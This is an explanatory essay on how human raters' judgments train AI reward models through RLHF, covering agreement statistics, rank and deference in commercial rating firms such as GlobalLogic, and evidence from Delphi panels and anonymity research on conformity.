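# Anonymity, status and deference among human raters who provide AI training feedback

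## How raters' judgments become a reward model, and what raters can know about each other

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their output. A developer pays raters (also called annotators, labelers or crowdworkers) to compare or score the system's responses, fits a statistical model to those judgments, and then adjusts the system until its responses score well on that model. The method suits tasks that have no answer key. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where a reader can pick one even though no test can settle which is better.

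Leading developers still use such raters. Anthropic states in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that workers on outside platforms help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. Outsiders know little about how this work is done. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Much of the public detail comes from datasets released by NVIDIA and a few OpenAI and Anthropic papers published between 2019 and 2022.

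### From one comparison to a trained system

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the AI system writes two responses. Response A gives three short steps. Response B gives the same steps and explains why hot water would shrink the wool. A rater reads both and picks one, and the record of that choice is a preference label.

Programmes differ in how they collect comparisons from raters. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*) had crowdworkers chat with the model, choose the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn, and continue the conversation from there. To build OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) asked raters to rank between four and nine responses and then split each ranking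 into pairs, so a ranking of nine yielded 36 pairs.

The labels go into a reward model. This is a second model, usually a language model with a new final layer, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give each response an even chance of being chosen. If 70 of 100 raters choose A, a gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 between the scores reproduces their split. A 90/10 split needs a gap of 2.20. Only the gap matters, so adding five points to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged.

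Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a penalty. In Lambert's derivation, the penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the rater chose. With 70 labels for A and 30 for B, the average penalty is −0.7 ln(p) − 0.3 ln(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to A, and it is smallest at p = 0.7. No programme collects 100 labels on one pair, but the reward model gets a similar effect by pooling thousands of similar pairs. The penalty does not depend on why a rater chose A, so the score gap is the same whether the 70 raters liked the shorter answer or guessed that their team leader would like it.

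Bai and colleagues compared the gaps between their reward model's scores with the choices crowdworkers made, and found that a model trained only on helpfulness data followed the formula's curve very closely.

In the last step, the AI system answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Raters never read most of the answers written at this stage, but a consistent preference in their labels, such as a liking for long answers, still shapes them.

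### Why programmes collect several labels, and what averaging assumes

Collecting one label per comparison is cheapest, and Ouyang and colleagues did this for most of their data. Others pay for more labels. For the NVIDIA dataset *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three raters score each response and added two more when the first three differed by more than two points on a five-point scale. For its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used three to five raters per item and averaged the three labels closest to each other.

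Combining several raters' judgments is meant to reduce error, since raters make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) measured the gain on comparisons of short summaries. A single rater agreed with the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters did so 77% of the time.

The expected gain depends on whether raters' errors are independent, meaning that one rater's error on an item gives no information about another's error on it. If three raters each match the researchers with probability 0.72, independently, their majority should match with probability 0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28, or 81%, but the observed rate was 77%. These raters shared a chat room, so influence between them might explain part of the gap, but more ordinary causes would be enough. Some pairs are hard for everybody,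 and the researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, which made their choices an unreliable standard. If two raters copied the third, the majority would match 72% of the time, the same as a single rater, even though the programme had paid all three.

Raters who never meet can still make the same mistakes, which is called correlated error. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. Raters who do not click the link make the same error, and adding more raters who do not click it will not average the error out.

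Training can also give raters a shared leaning. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters from one vendor mostly gave firm verdicts, while raters from another clustered near "about equal". Wang and colleagues suspect the vendors' training caused the difference, though the second group may also have had easier prompts. Even one rater's labels may not be independent of each other. Ouyang and colleagues found the pairs from a single ranking so closely related that treating them as separate data points made the reward model overfit.

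Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, set out when averaging raters' judgments can be expected to work. Raters must understand the question in the same way, hold reasonably stable views on it, and use an interface that records those views without distorting them. They think many comparisons with an obvious winner meet these conditions, but doubt that contested judgments about values do.

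### Agreement, and why it is not accuracy

Agreement is how often raters give the same label. In its raw form it is a percentage, and it needs a baseline, because raters who guess will also coincide some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With raw agreement p₀ and the agreement expected by chance pₑ,

kappa = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Say two raters mark 100 responses as acceptable or harmful. Each marks 80 as acceptable, and they agree on 74. Two people marking 80% acceptable at random would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of items. Kappa divides the raters' agreement above chance (0.06) by the most they could have reached (0.32), which gives about 0.19. If each had used the two labels equally often, the same 74% agreement would give a kappa of 0.48.

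Correcting for chance agreement also makes different tasks comparable. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) report that they agreed with each other about 60% of the time when picking the best of four texts, where guessing gives 25%. This is lower than the 73% agreement among researchers who chose between two summaries, but kappa is nearly the same for the two tasks (0.47 and 0.46) if the raters in each study used the options about equally often.

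Neither number measures whether the labels are right. Two independent raters who are each right 84% of the time on a two-way choice will agree on 73% of items. Two raters who are each right only 70% of the time will also agree on 73% if one copies the other on a little over a third of the items, so the agreement rate alone can't distinguish the two pairs.

Published agreement figures should therefore be read with care. In HelpSteer2, weighted kappa for helpfulness, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, rose from 0.465 to 0.706 and finally to 0.791. Clearer guidelines account for some of the rise. But Wang and colleagues also kept only the three closest labels on each item, removed raters who often disagreed with the rest, and dropped items with wide disagreement. Together these steps removed about half of all annotations. The higher figure of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference was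 also calculated after filtering. Discussion also raises agreement. The researchers in the summary project agreed on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, and on about 95% of those they had discussed. They may have caught real mistakes in those discussions, or one of them may have given way, and the percentage doesn't distinguish between the two.

Low agreement is also hard to interpret, because raters disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is very small, but the results suggest that much of the disagreement between raters comes from each rater's own inconsistency. Presumably, a colleague's opinion most easily changes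 the choices that raters make inconsistently.

### What one rater can know about another

Raters on the same project may know three distinct kinds of things about each other. They may know who else is on the project, by name or by a recognisable handle. They may see status cues, which are visible signs of seniority, expertise or reputation, such as a "lead reviewer" tag beside a comment. They may also see the label another rater has already given the item they are judging.

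Raters can see each other's labels without learning names or ranks, as when a screen reads "two of three raters chose B". Later judgments can then drift towards the earlier ones, which is called herding, even though nobody knows whom they are following. Raters can also know who else will label an item without seeing that person's label. For example, a rater may give a blind label, before seeing anyone else's, but know that the team leader will label the same item next. The blind label protects against copying, but the rater can still guess what the leader will say and choose a label to match. This is also deference, which means choosing or changing a label because of who holds another view, and not because of the reasons for it. A consensus meeting, where raters talk until they settle on one label, usually reveals identity, rank and labels all at once.

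The early OpenAI and Anthropic projects put raters in contact with researchers, and in at least one case with each other. Stiennon and colleagues ran a chat room where raters discussed difficult comparisons with each other, and showed workers cases of disagreement to help them improve. Ouyang and colleagues answered questions from about 40 contractors in a shared chat room. Bai and colleagues invited selected crowdworkers to a Slack channel, which they said was for ensuring fair pay and reporting problems. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the channel more broadly as a place to discuss hard cases, and objects that it diluted the crowdworkers' judgment with the researchers' own.

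Under peer anonymity raters cannot identify one another, but supervisors may still know exactly who gave each label, so it does not reduce pressure from supervisors. Programmes have good reasons to keep track of who gave each label. They have to pay people, find those who click at random, and learn how much weight each person's "slightly better" deserves. In the summary project, researchers kept a profile of every rater and worked out how confident that rater's label had to be before it would match the researchers' own 80% of the time. When the same team surveyed raters about their ethnicity and gender, it made the survey anonymous and promised that it would not affect hiring or firing.

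### Two reasons to follow another rater

A rater who sees a colleague's answer may follow it because it is evidence. Suppose a rater must decide which of two responses, A or B, gives the correct dose of a drug. The rater leans towards A and is right on such questions 70% of the time. A pharmacist on the team, who is right 90% of the time and has judged independently, chose B. The odds in favour of B are (0.9/0.1) × (0.3/0.7), or nearly 4 to 1, so a rater who wants to be correct should switch. But the programme then records the pharmacist's opinion twice and loses the rater's own.

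The other reason is that disagreeing can lead to an uncomfortable conversation, a lower quality score, or the loss of the job. Some of these consequences are written into the quality rules. Wang and colleagues describe removing the labels of HelpSteer2 raters who consistently disagreed with others. *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset labelled by 70 full-time crowdworkers, required inspected batches to reach at least 90% agreement to pass. A rater who knows of such a rule has a motive to predict the common answer, even if colleagues and their labels stay hidden.

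It is unclear whether programmes gain much from screening raters on agreement. Stiennon and colleagues hired workers partly for their agreement with the researchers, but found that leaving out data from low-agreement workers did not improve their reward model. Bai and colleagues chose workers for the quality of their writing, without screening on agreement, and found that crowdworkers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time.

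Raters may follow a colleague's answer because they treat it as evidence or because they fear the consequences of disagreeing, and the two reasons call for different remedies. Raters who treat the answer as evidence will keep following it even when nobody will learn what they chose, as long as they can see it. Fear of the consequences should fade once labels are private, but hiding the colleague's answer may not stop fearful raters from following it, since they can still guess what it was.

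For a factual label, following an expert may move the answer towards the truth, and somebody can later check the dose. Preference labels have no answer key, so a later check can't reveal that a rater deferred. If the question is which explanation of the wine stain a rater would rather receive, the team leader's taste is poor evidence of the rater's. If the programme wants to know how people divide, the 70/30 split is the finding, and each rater who switches to match the majority makes it slightly less accurate. Raters may not notice that they have switched. Ghafouri and colleagues review decades of research in which people formed preferences on the spot from whatever was in view, which here would include a senior colleague's choice.

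How much harm deference does depends on what the labels are for. Coyne separates three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, supply evidence about facts or a community's views, or decide with some authority of their own as representatives of the public. In the first role, deferring to a researcher is close to doing the job properly. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning their model partly to their own preferences. Deferring to a senior rater in that role helps only as far as the senior rater understands what the designers want. If raters represent the public, deference defeats the purpose, and so, according to Coyne, does using agreement as the test of quality. Many real instructions leave the role unclear. A rater asked to pick the more "helpful" response may be reporting a fact, a taste or a guess at company policy, and a colleague's label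 is relevant to each in a different way.

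## Rank and consensus meetings in commercial AI rating

The best-documented case of raters who differ in rank and have to settle their disagreements comes from GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi. Its workers in the United States judge and rewrite answers from Gemini, Google's AI assistant. The Guardian described their work in September 2025, and other journalists and a union have interviewed some of the raters. These accounts give a fair idea of the raters' working conditions, but none of them measured how many labels those conditions changed.

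### Super raters, generalists and the clock

GlobalLogic divides its staff into generalist raters and "super raters". Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reports that generalists start at $16 an hour, while super raters earn $20 or more, usually because they have a master's degree or a doctorate. Both groups do the same kind of work. Task leads rank above both groups. One of them, Ricardo Levario, is a former school employee who joined in 2023 as one of the first 25 super raters.

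The title "super rater" signals status, but it is a poor guide to who is right about a given item. The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google's AI bot* describes humanities academics who took these jobs, and a doctorate in English is little help in rating an answer about chemotherapy. Google used to encourage raters to pass specialist items to someone with the right knowledge. In late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. A rater who doesn't fully understand an item has good reason to follow a colleague who seems to know more.

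Raters also work against a timer. One GlobalLogic subcontractor told the union's researchers that she had five minutes per task and that managers watched her times closely. Of the 160 US data workers the researchers surveyed at 28 firms, 69% had to meet an estimated time for each task. More than half of those thought the estimates were often too short for accurate work. The researchers tested the survey on union members and recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to answer.

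### What happens when two raters differ

According to the Guardian, GlobalLogic gave items to a second rater, and the two raters held a consensus meeting when their ratings differed. One worker said that in practice the more domineering rater made the other change their answers.

Suppose two raters each pick the better of two responses 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both will be right on 49% of items and both wrong on 9%, which leaves 42% to discuss. If the discussion finds the better response in four out of five of those cases, 83% of the final labels are right. If the same rater always wins, the final labels are that rater's own, and 70% are right. The company has then paid for two ratings and a meeting but has the accuracy of a single rating. In either case, the raters agree on every item after the meeting, so the agreement rate would not reveal the problem.

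The worker's remark, a single anonymous account, is decent evidence that such meetings took place and that at least one participant found them coercive. It can't show how often ratings differed, how often somebody gave way, or whether the changed answers were worse. It also doesn't show that dominance came from rank, since the domineering rater could have been a generalist with a forceful manner.

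Allison Harbin, who worked on Gemini through GlobalLogic and spoke under her own name, described a different arrangement. She told The Christian Science Monitor that when she and her colleagues disagreed about how to word an answer to a sensitive question, people above them had the final say. She complained that these people were not ethicists.

Google's search raters were settling disagreements in a similar way more than a decade earlier. In Search Engine Land's *An Interview With A Google Search Quality Rater*, an anonymous employee of the contractor Lionbridge said that about six people rated each task, as far as he could tell from their comments. If their ratings differed, they had to reach agreement through written comments before the rating was submitted. If they couldn't, a moderator, usually a promoted rater, read the comments and decided. Search Engine Roundtable's *A Google Quality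 Rater Interviewed* dates the interview to January 2012.

This rater thought the system worked well. Other raters generally agreed with him once he explained his reasons, and he had needed a moderator only once. But he said Lionbridge tracked how many of his tasks came back because of a disagreement and how long he took to resolve them, so a rater who conceded at once would have looked efficient. A person who usually prevails also has little way of knowing why the others gave in. He and the Guardian's source may have been describing similar exchanges from opposite sides.

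### Reasons to give way at GlobalLogic

Raters at GlobalLogic had reason to worry about their jobs. The company had about 1,800 raters on the project in January 2025 and about 1,400 by May, after hundreds of layoffs. Goreja, citing WIRED, reported that more than 200 of Google's contract raters were laid off later that year, most of them at GlobalLogic. Fraizer adds that GlobalLogic planned to have low-level leaders oversee performance reviews. Under that plan, a rater who contested a lead's rating would be arguing with someone involved in their next review.

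GlobalLogic also restricted how raters could talk to each other. After union members circulated a survey about pay in January 2025, it banned the use of its internal social channels during working hours. It fired Levario in February. The union alleges in a federal complaint that the company fired him for starting conversations about wages (Eidelson, 2025, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*). The dispute was about pay, not ratings, but raters who saw a task lead lose his job after speaking up might well hesitate to contest anything.

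By May 2025, another rule prevented content moderators at GlobalLogic from asking each other many questions, while the company still expected them to be 97% accurate. Raters who talk less should copy each other less, but they still need to know what counts as correct. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the written guidance did not cover the range of responses the worker had to rate, so the remaining source of answers is the people who mark the raters' work.

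Meetings may also cost raters money. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that many remote workers in Europe and the US who train language models aren't paid for meetings. No public source shows whether GlobalLogic paid raters for its consensus meetings. If a company doesn't pay for them, raters can get back to paid work soonest by agreeing.

### Google's reply

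A Google spokesperson told the Guardian that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models", as Tangermann relays in *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army*. The spokesperson said raters give external feedback that helps the company measure how well its systems work.

If Google uses the ratings only for measurement, deferential ratings are not used to train a reward model. They could still mislead Google about which version of Gemini is better, and the company presumably acts on such measurements. The statement also covers only part of the work that the workers describe. Levario told Fraizer that he often rewrote AI responses and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products. Google has not published enough to show whether any of GlobalLogic's ratings serve as preference labels. The case is therefore good evidence of how a large company organises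 its raters, but weaker evidence of how reward models are trained.

### Who sees a label after the first rater

Labels can also change outside consensus meetings. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied image labelling at companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia in 2019, and interviewed 24 people there and at other firms. Every company had at least two layers of control above the annotators: reviewers, who confirm or correct labels, and quality analysts. Team leaders and project managers often came in between.

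*Making Data Work Count* (2023), based on 160 hours of observation in 2022, describes a similar hierarchy at two annotation centres in India. Senior annotators checked the work of junior ones, a team lead ran each group of eight to ten, and managers dealt with the client. Many of the leads and managers had started as annotators.

These studies, the search rater's account and the GlobalLogic case suggest the following sequence, though a given project may skip some steps.

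| Step | Who acts | Can they see the earlier label? | What can happen to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rating | Rater | There is none yet | – |
| Second rating | Another rater | Only if the software shows it | Nothing; a second label joins it |
| Consensus meeting | Both raters | Yes | Either rater may change their label |
| Review | Reviewer or team lead | Yes | The reviewer confirms or replaces it |
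| Quality check | Quality analyst or moderator | Yes | The analyst accepts it, returns it or picks between rival labels |
| Delivery | Client | Yes | The client accepts it, rejects it or corrects it |

Only the first two steps can produce a blind label. From the consensus meeting onwards, everyone is reacting to an existing label. This can help, because a reviewer may catch a slip that the rater would have been glad to correct. But a reviewer who confirms a label after seeing it has not given an independent judgment, and may have been swayed by the label. Junior raters can also influence senior reviewers in this way.

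Review is also attractive because independent ratings cost more. In Buenos Aires, one team had to count vehicles on video from a petrol station and assigned each annotator a single type of vehicle. The quality analyst worried that nobody could check the counts, and said the client would not pay for cross-checking.

Miceli and colleagues found that companies mostly kept no record of who had made which decision about a label, or why. A developer who buys data without such records can't tell whether three people reached a label separately or a team lead overwrote it. A rejected label may still stay in the data. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) notes that on crowdwork platforms, the people who commission the work keep full rights to the data even if they reject the work.

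### Deference to managers and clients

Annotators in the study by Miceli and colleagues usually took their doubts to superiors rather than settling them with each other. Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, said that if she couldn't answer an annotator's question, she asked the team leader, who could ask the quality analysts, who could ask the client. She recalled an earlier project in which she had been certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it. She concluded that she had been wrong all along and that the correction had put the team back on track.

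The client also influenced decisions without being consulted. A rater can defer to what they think the client wants without seeing anyone else's label. In the petrol station project, the client had set no categories, so the team invented them. They started with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then argued about whether an SUV was a car. The quality analyst said they tried to guess what the client would value most.

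The founder of the labelling company in Sofia said that when they were unsure, they usually obeyed the client, whose interpretation was normally the one that made sense. One of her projects required annotators to sort faces by age, sex and ethnicity. The researchers expected this to be difficult, but the annotators called it easy and raised no questions. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), another study of full-time annotators, likewise found that they rarely questioned the influence of managers and clients over how they understood the data. Asking raters whether they feel pressured will not reveal this influence if they don't experience it as pressure.

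In image labelling, deferring to the client is often reasonable, since a client who pays for a count of vans can decide what qualifies as a van. But a rater who has spent a year learning to ask "what would the client want?" may well keep asking it when labelling preferences, where the instruction is to pick the more helpful answer.

These studies can't show how common the habit is among preference raters. Miceli and colleagues chose companies with clear hierarchies so they could trace decisions to particular people. The workers came from poor neighbourhoods in Buenos Aires and from refugee and migrant communities in Sofia, and had more to lose than most. Several of the Sofia interviews also contained little detail because the annotators spoke limited English.

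The US survey suggests that some of the same conditions exist in AI rating. In it, 50% of respondents said their employer's measures for staying in good standing were somewhat unclear, and 36% said they were very unclear. When the written standard is vague, workers benefit from knowing a reviewer's tastes. One former worker for the platform Outlier, an expert in business, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer with no expertise in the subject had marked their response down. In this case, the reviewer's rank counted for more than the worker's expertise. The worker could appeal, but managers often advised workers to raise their average by doing more tasks instead, which left the worker little reason to contest the next decision.

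### What laboratories have published about their raters

The fullest accounts from leading laboratories are now several years old and describe much smaller operations. Researchers in these accounts took opposite views on whether raters should agree with them. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI screened applicants partly on agreement with the researchers. The raters they hired agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A separate group from the same suppliers, who had not been screened and had produced no training data, agreed with each other about 77% of the time. The difference is small, but it provides no evidence that screening made the raters agree.

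Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did not screen for agreement, though they banned a few people whose work was very poor. In a passage Coyne quotes, they say they mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and hoped that a large and varied set of opinions would be worth as much as a smaller set they had checked more thoroughly. That policy removes one motive for guessing what the researchers think. It may also help explain why these crowdworkers agreed with the researchers less often than raters did in OpenAI's summary project, where researchers selected and coached the raters. But the two projects used different tasks, and dialogue may be harder to judge than short summaries.

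DeepMind took a third approach in 2022. According to Coyne, Glaese and colleagues asked raters whether a response had broken a specific rule, such as one against offering financial advice. A junior rater arguing with a senior one can point to such a rule, which is easier than defending a judgment like "I found this answer more helpful."

More recent disclosures contain little about working conditions. Anthropic's 2026 system card names the tasks that outside workers do, and NVIDIA's dataset papers give the number of raters per item and the rules for discarding labels. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how it wants its models to behave. But Lambert points out that outsiders don't know how OpenAI applies it when collecting data, so they can't check whether a model behaves as OpenAI intended in its instructions to raters. Most of what is public about rank and consensus meetings comes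 from workers who were willing to talk.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether preference raters' labels change with what they know about their human colleagues. Such a study would randomly assign raters to see or not see a colleague's name, rank or choice, and give every group the same pairs of AI responses. In other kinds of labelling, researchers have tested discussion between raters and payment for agreement, but those results may not apply to preference rating, which has no answer key.

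Lambert lists several related questions as open: how a rater's workplace affects the data, how to measure the effect of the interface, whether repeated labelling changes a person's preferences, and whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. A company that holds consensus meetings could answer part of the question about rank from its own records, if it keeps the ratings made before each meeting. It would need to compare how often the junior rater changed their rating with how often the junior rater had been wrong.

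## Delphi panels: anonymous judgment in rounds

In a consensus meeting like GlobalLogic's, the more forceful person may win. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute in California, tried to avoid this problem in the early 1950s when they wanted reliable estimates from panels of experts. Their solution, the Delphi method, keeps the experts apart. Panellists answer a questionnaire privately, see an anonymous summary of the panel's answers, and may then change their own.

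In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) matched each feature of the method to a fault of meetings. The person who talks most tends to sway a group, though how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know, so panellists stay anonymous. Much of what people say in meetings serves their own interests, so a coordinator controls what passes between panellists. Members also feel pressure to conform, so the group's answer is a median or another statistic, and nobody has to agree with it.

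Many tests of Delphi use questions whose answers the researchers can look up, so they can show whether a group became more accurate.

### One question through two rounds

A coordinator chooses the panellists, writes the questions and collects the private answers. The coordinator then reports to the panel the median (the middle answer) and often the two quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. Some panels get more feedback, as in *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* (Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues, 2024), where experts received the mean, a measure of spread, a summary of written comments and their own earlier answers. Panellists then answer again. The process stops after a set number of rounds or once the panel reaches consensus.

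Suppose seven people estimate the height of the world's tallest building. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) asked students this question in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, and their answer key gave 2,723 feet. The estimates below are invented.

| Panellist | First answer (feet) | Second answer (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| B | 1,400 | 1,900 |
| C | 1,700 | 2,400 |
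| D | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| E | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| F | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| G | 5,000 | 3,000 |

After the first round the coordinator reports a median of 2,000 feet and quartiles of 1,400 and 2,800. D, E and F keep their answers. The others move towards the median, and C goes past it, perhaps after remembering that the building has more than 160 floors. The new median is 2,400, so the panel's error has dropped from 723 feet to 323.

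That improvement depends entirely on C. If C had stopped at 1,900, three answers would still lie below 2,000 and three above it, so the median would not have moved. The average error of the individual panellists would still have fallen, from 1,038 feet to 567, because the wildest guesses became less extreme. Researchers who score individual answers can therefore find a large improvement even when it doesn't help a coordinator who uses the median.

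### The RAND experiments

Dalkey and his team ran ten or eleven experiments in 1968 (his report gives both numbers), mostly with students from the University of California, Los Angeles. The team asked for figures that the students could estimate but were unlikely to know, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965.

One experiment compared the Delphi method with discussion. Ten graduate students working at RAND for the summer formed two groups of five. Each group answered ten questions by discussion and ten by anonymous questionnaire, with four rounds of estimates. The discussions were orderly. Each had a randomly chosen leader, and the group listed what it knew and tried several ways of reaching an answer before settling on one. The questionnaire answers were closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion answers on seven. If the two methods were equally good, the questionnaire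 would do at least this well about 13% of the time, so the result is weak evidence by itself.

In another experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions privately, saw the medians and quartiles, and answered again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three before answering a third time. Feedback made the overall median more accurate on eight questions and less accurate on four. Discussion then made it more accurate on nine and less accurate on eight.

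Dalkey also cites a study by Campbell, in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators. The Delphi forecasts beat those of groups that worked however they liked on 13 indicators and lost on two. When the Delphi groups later met to discuss some of their forecasts, they made seven out of nine worse, but the other groups improved six out of nine in the same kind of meeting. Discussion therefore does not always damage estimates, but it may have less to add once people have seen each other's figures.

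Over the whole series, one round of feedback made the group median more accurate on 89 questions and less accurate on 51, and left 80 unchanged. To check whether people improved merely by thinking again, Dalkey had one group answer the same questions a day later without feedback. Its median improved on nine questions and worsened on nine. Another group tried again after half an hour, and improved on four but worsened on seven. A group that did receive feedback after the one-day gap improved on eight and worsened on five. The numbers are small, but the gain seems to have come from seeing other answers rather than from the second attempt.

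Seeing a summary of other people's guesses helped partly because the students who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed theirs. When the less accurate students moved towards the group, they pulled its average towards the people who knew more. Gürçay and colleagues propose a similar model, in which each person averages their own estimate with the group's median and gives their own more weight if they are confident. Someone in a group of ten who expects to do better than six of the others would put 60% of the weight on their own estimate. In both explanations, feedback helps only if the people who hold more firmly to their own estimates know more than the others.

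The RAND results also held for predictions about the near future. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, asked eight groups of about 20 people to make such predictions and found Delphi at least as effective as it was for almanac questions.

### Twelve wins, two losses and two ties

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed the experiments published up to then. Delphi groups beat statistical groups in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. (Gürçay and colleagues cite the review for 23 wins, but its abstract gives 12.) Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two.

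If the methods were equally good, a record of 12 to 2 or better would occur less than 1% of the time, and a record of 5 to 1 or better about 11%. The evidence against discussion is therefore much weaker than the evidence against simple averaging. A tally of wins also counts a tiny improvement the same as a large one. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured procedures.

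Comparing Delphi panels with statistical groups or discussion groups doesn't isolate the effect of anonymity. In a statistical group, people answer alone and the researcher averages their answers. They know no more about each other than Delphi panellists do, so this comparison measures the effect of feedback and a second attempt. Members of a discussion group know who is speaking, but they also hear each other's reasons, see no table of medians and often have to agree on one answer. Any of these differences could explain a worse result.

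To measure the effect of anonymity by itself, researchers would have to run two panels with the same rounds and feedback, and attach names to the answers in only one. None of the RAND experiments above did this. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published alongside the review, notes that there were few validation studies and that these often left out the relevant conditions. The 12 favorable results in the review do not show that anonymity itself helped.

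### Agreement after feedback

Many Delphi panels continue until they reach consensus, but agreement after feedback is a less reliable sign of accuracy than agreement before it. In the RAND experiments, groups whose private answers were close together before feedback had smaller errors on average, though the link was weak on any single question (a correlation of 0.26). After feedback, the same degree of agreement went with larger errors. Dalkey thought the groups had converged too much. People's answers moved toward the median far more strongly than toward the truth, and groups that were very accurate to begin with tended to become less accurate when they changed their answers.

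Panellists can come to agree more closely without becoming more accurate as a group. Suppose each one moves halfway to the group's mean, m, so that someone who first answered x now answers (x + m) / 2. The spread of the answers halves, but their mean is still m, so it is no closer to the truth. After enough rounds of this, the panellists will agree almost perfectly on m, however wrong it is.

A more direct test is to give the panel false feedback. Tolon (2005), in *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, asked people with a background in mathematics to estimate the areas of irregular shapes, then gave them false figures as the group's response. Most of them moved towards the false figures, even though they had more than enough training to reach reasonable answers by themselves. More rounds strengthened the effect, and the panellists mostly grew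 more confident.

A panellist who trusts the coordinator has some reason to change their answer, since several competent people appear to have reached a different one. Anonymity does not remove this reason, because it does not depend on names or rank. The experiment also shows how much power the coordinator has over the result. In 1974 RAND published a critique of its own method that objected, among other things, to manipulated group suggestion.

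### Conformity among people who cannot see each other

Tolon's panellists may have moved only because they believed the figures. Other research suggests that anonymity can also strengthen a group's social influence. According to the social identity account, people sometimes think of themselves as individuals and sometimes as members of a group. Seeing faces draws attention to individual differences. Without faces, people know little about each other except that they belong to the same group, so if they already feel part of it, they give its norms more weight.

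Postmes, Spears and colleagues (2001), in *Social Influence in Computer-Mediated Communication*, tested this with 75 students in 21 small groups. The students sat in separate cubicles and unscrambled sentences about either efficiency or helping people, which was meant to put one of those values in their minds. They then played a game against another group, to give them a sense of membership. Finally, they discussed by computer how an overstretched hospital should cope. Only some groups saw photographs of their members on the screen.

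Afterwards each student privately proposed a solution, and coders who did not know the conditions rated how much it emphasized efficiency on a five-point scale. In the groups without photographs, the solutions averaged 3.70 after the efficiency sentences and 2.51 after the helping sentences. In the groups with photographs, they averaged 2.98 after the efficiency sentences and 3.75 after the helping sentences, but this difference was not statistically significant.

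In a second experiment with 16 groups of four, only two members of each group unscrambled the efficiency sentences. The other two used more and more efficiency words as the discussion went on if the group was anonymous, but not if they could see photographs. Members of the anonymous groups also identified more strongly with their group, and this stronger identification statistically accounted for most of anonymity's effect on the solutions they proposed.

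The hospital problem has no correct answer, so in that respect it is closer to preference rating than the RAND questions are. But these were small experiments, and several well-known findings about this kind of priming have failed to replicate, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. *The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts* (Huang and Li, 2016) pooled 13 journal articles and found a small positive average correlation of 0.16 between anonymity and conformity. The correlation was 0.33 when anonymity meant that people could not see each other, but Huang and Li lacked evidence of an effect for physical anonymity. Even a correlation of zero would count against the idea that hiding people from each other stops them conforming.

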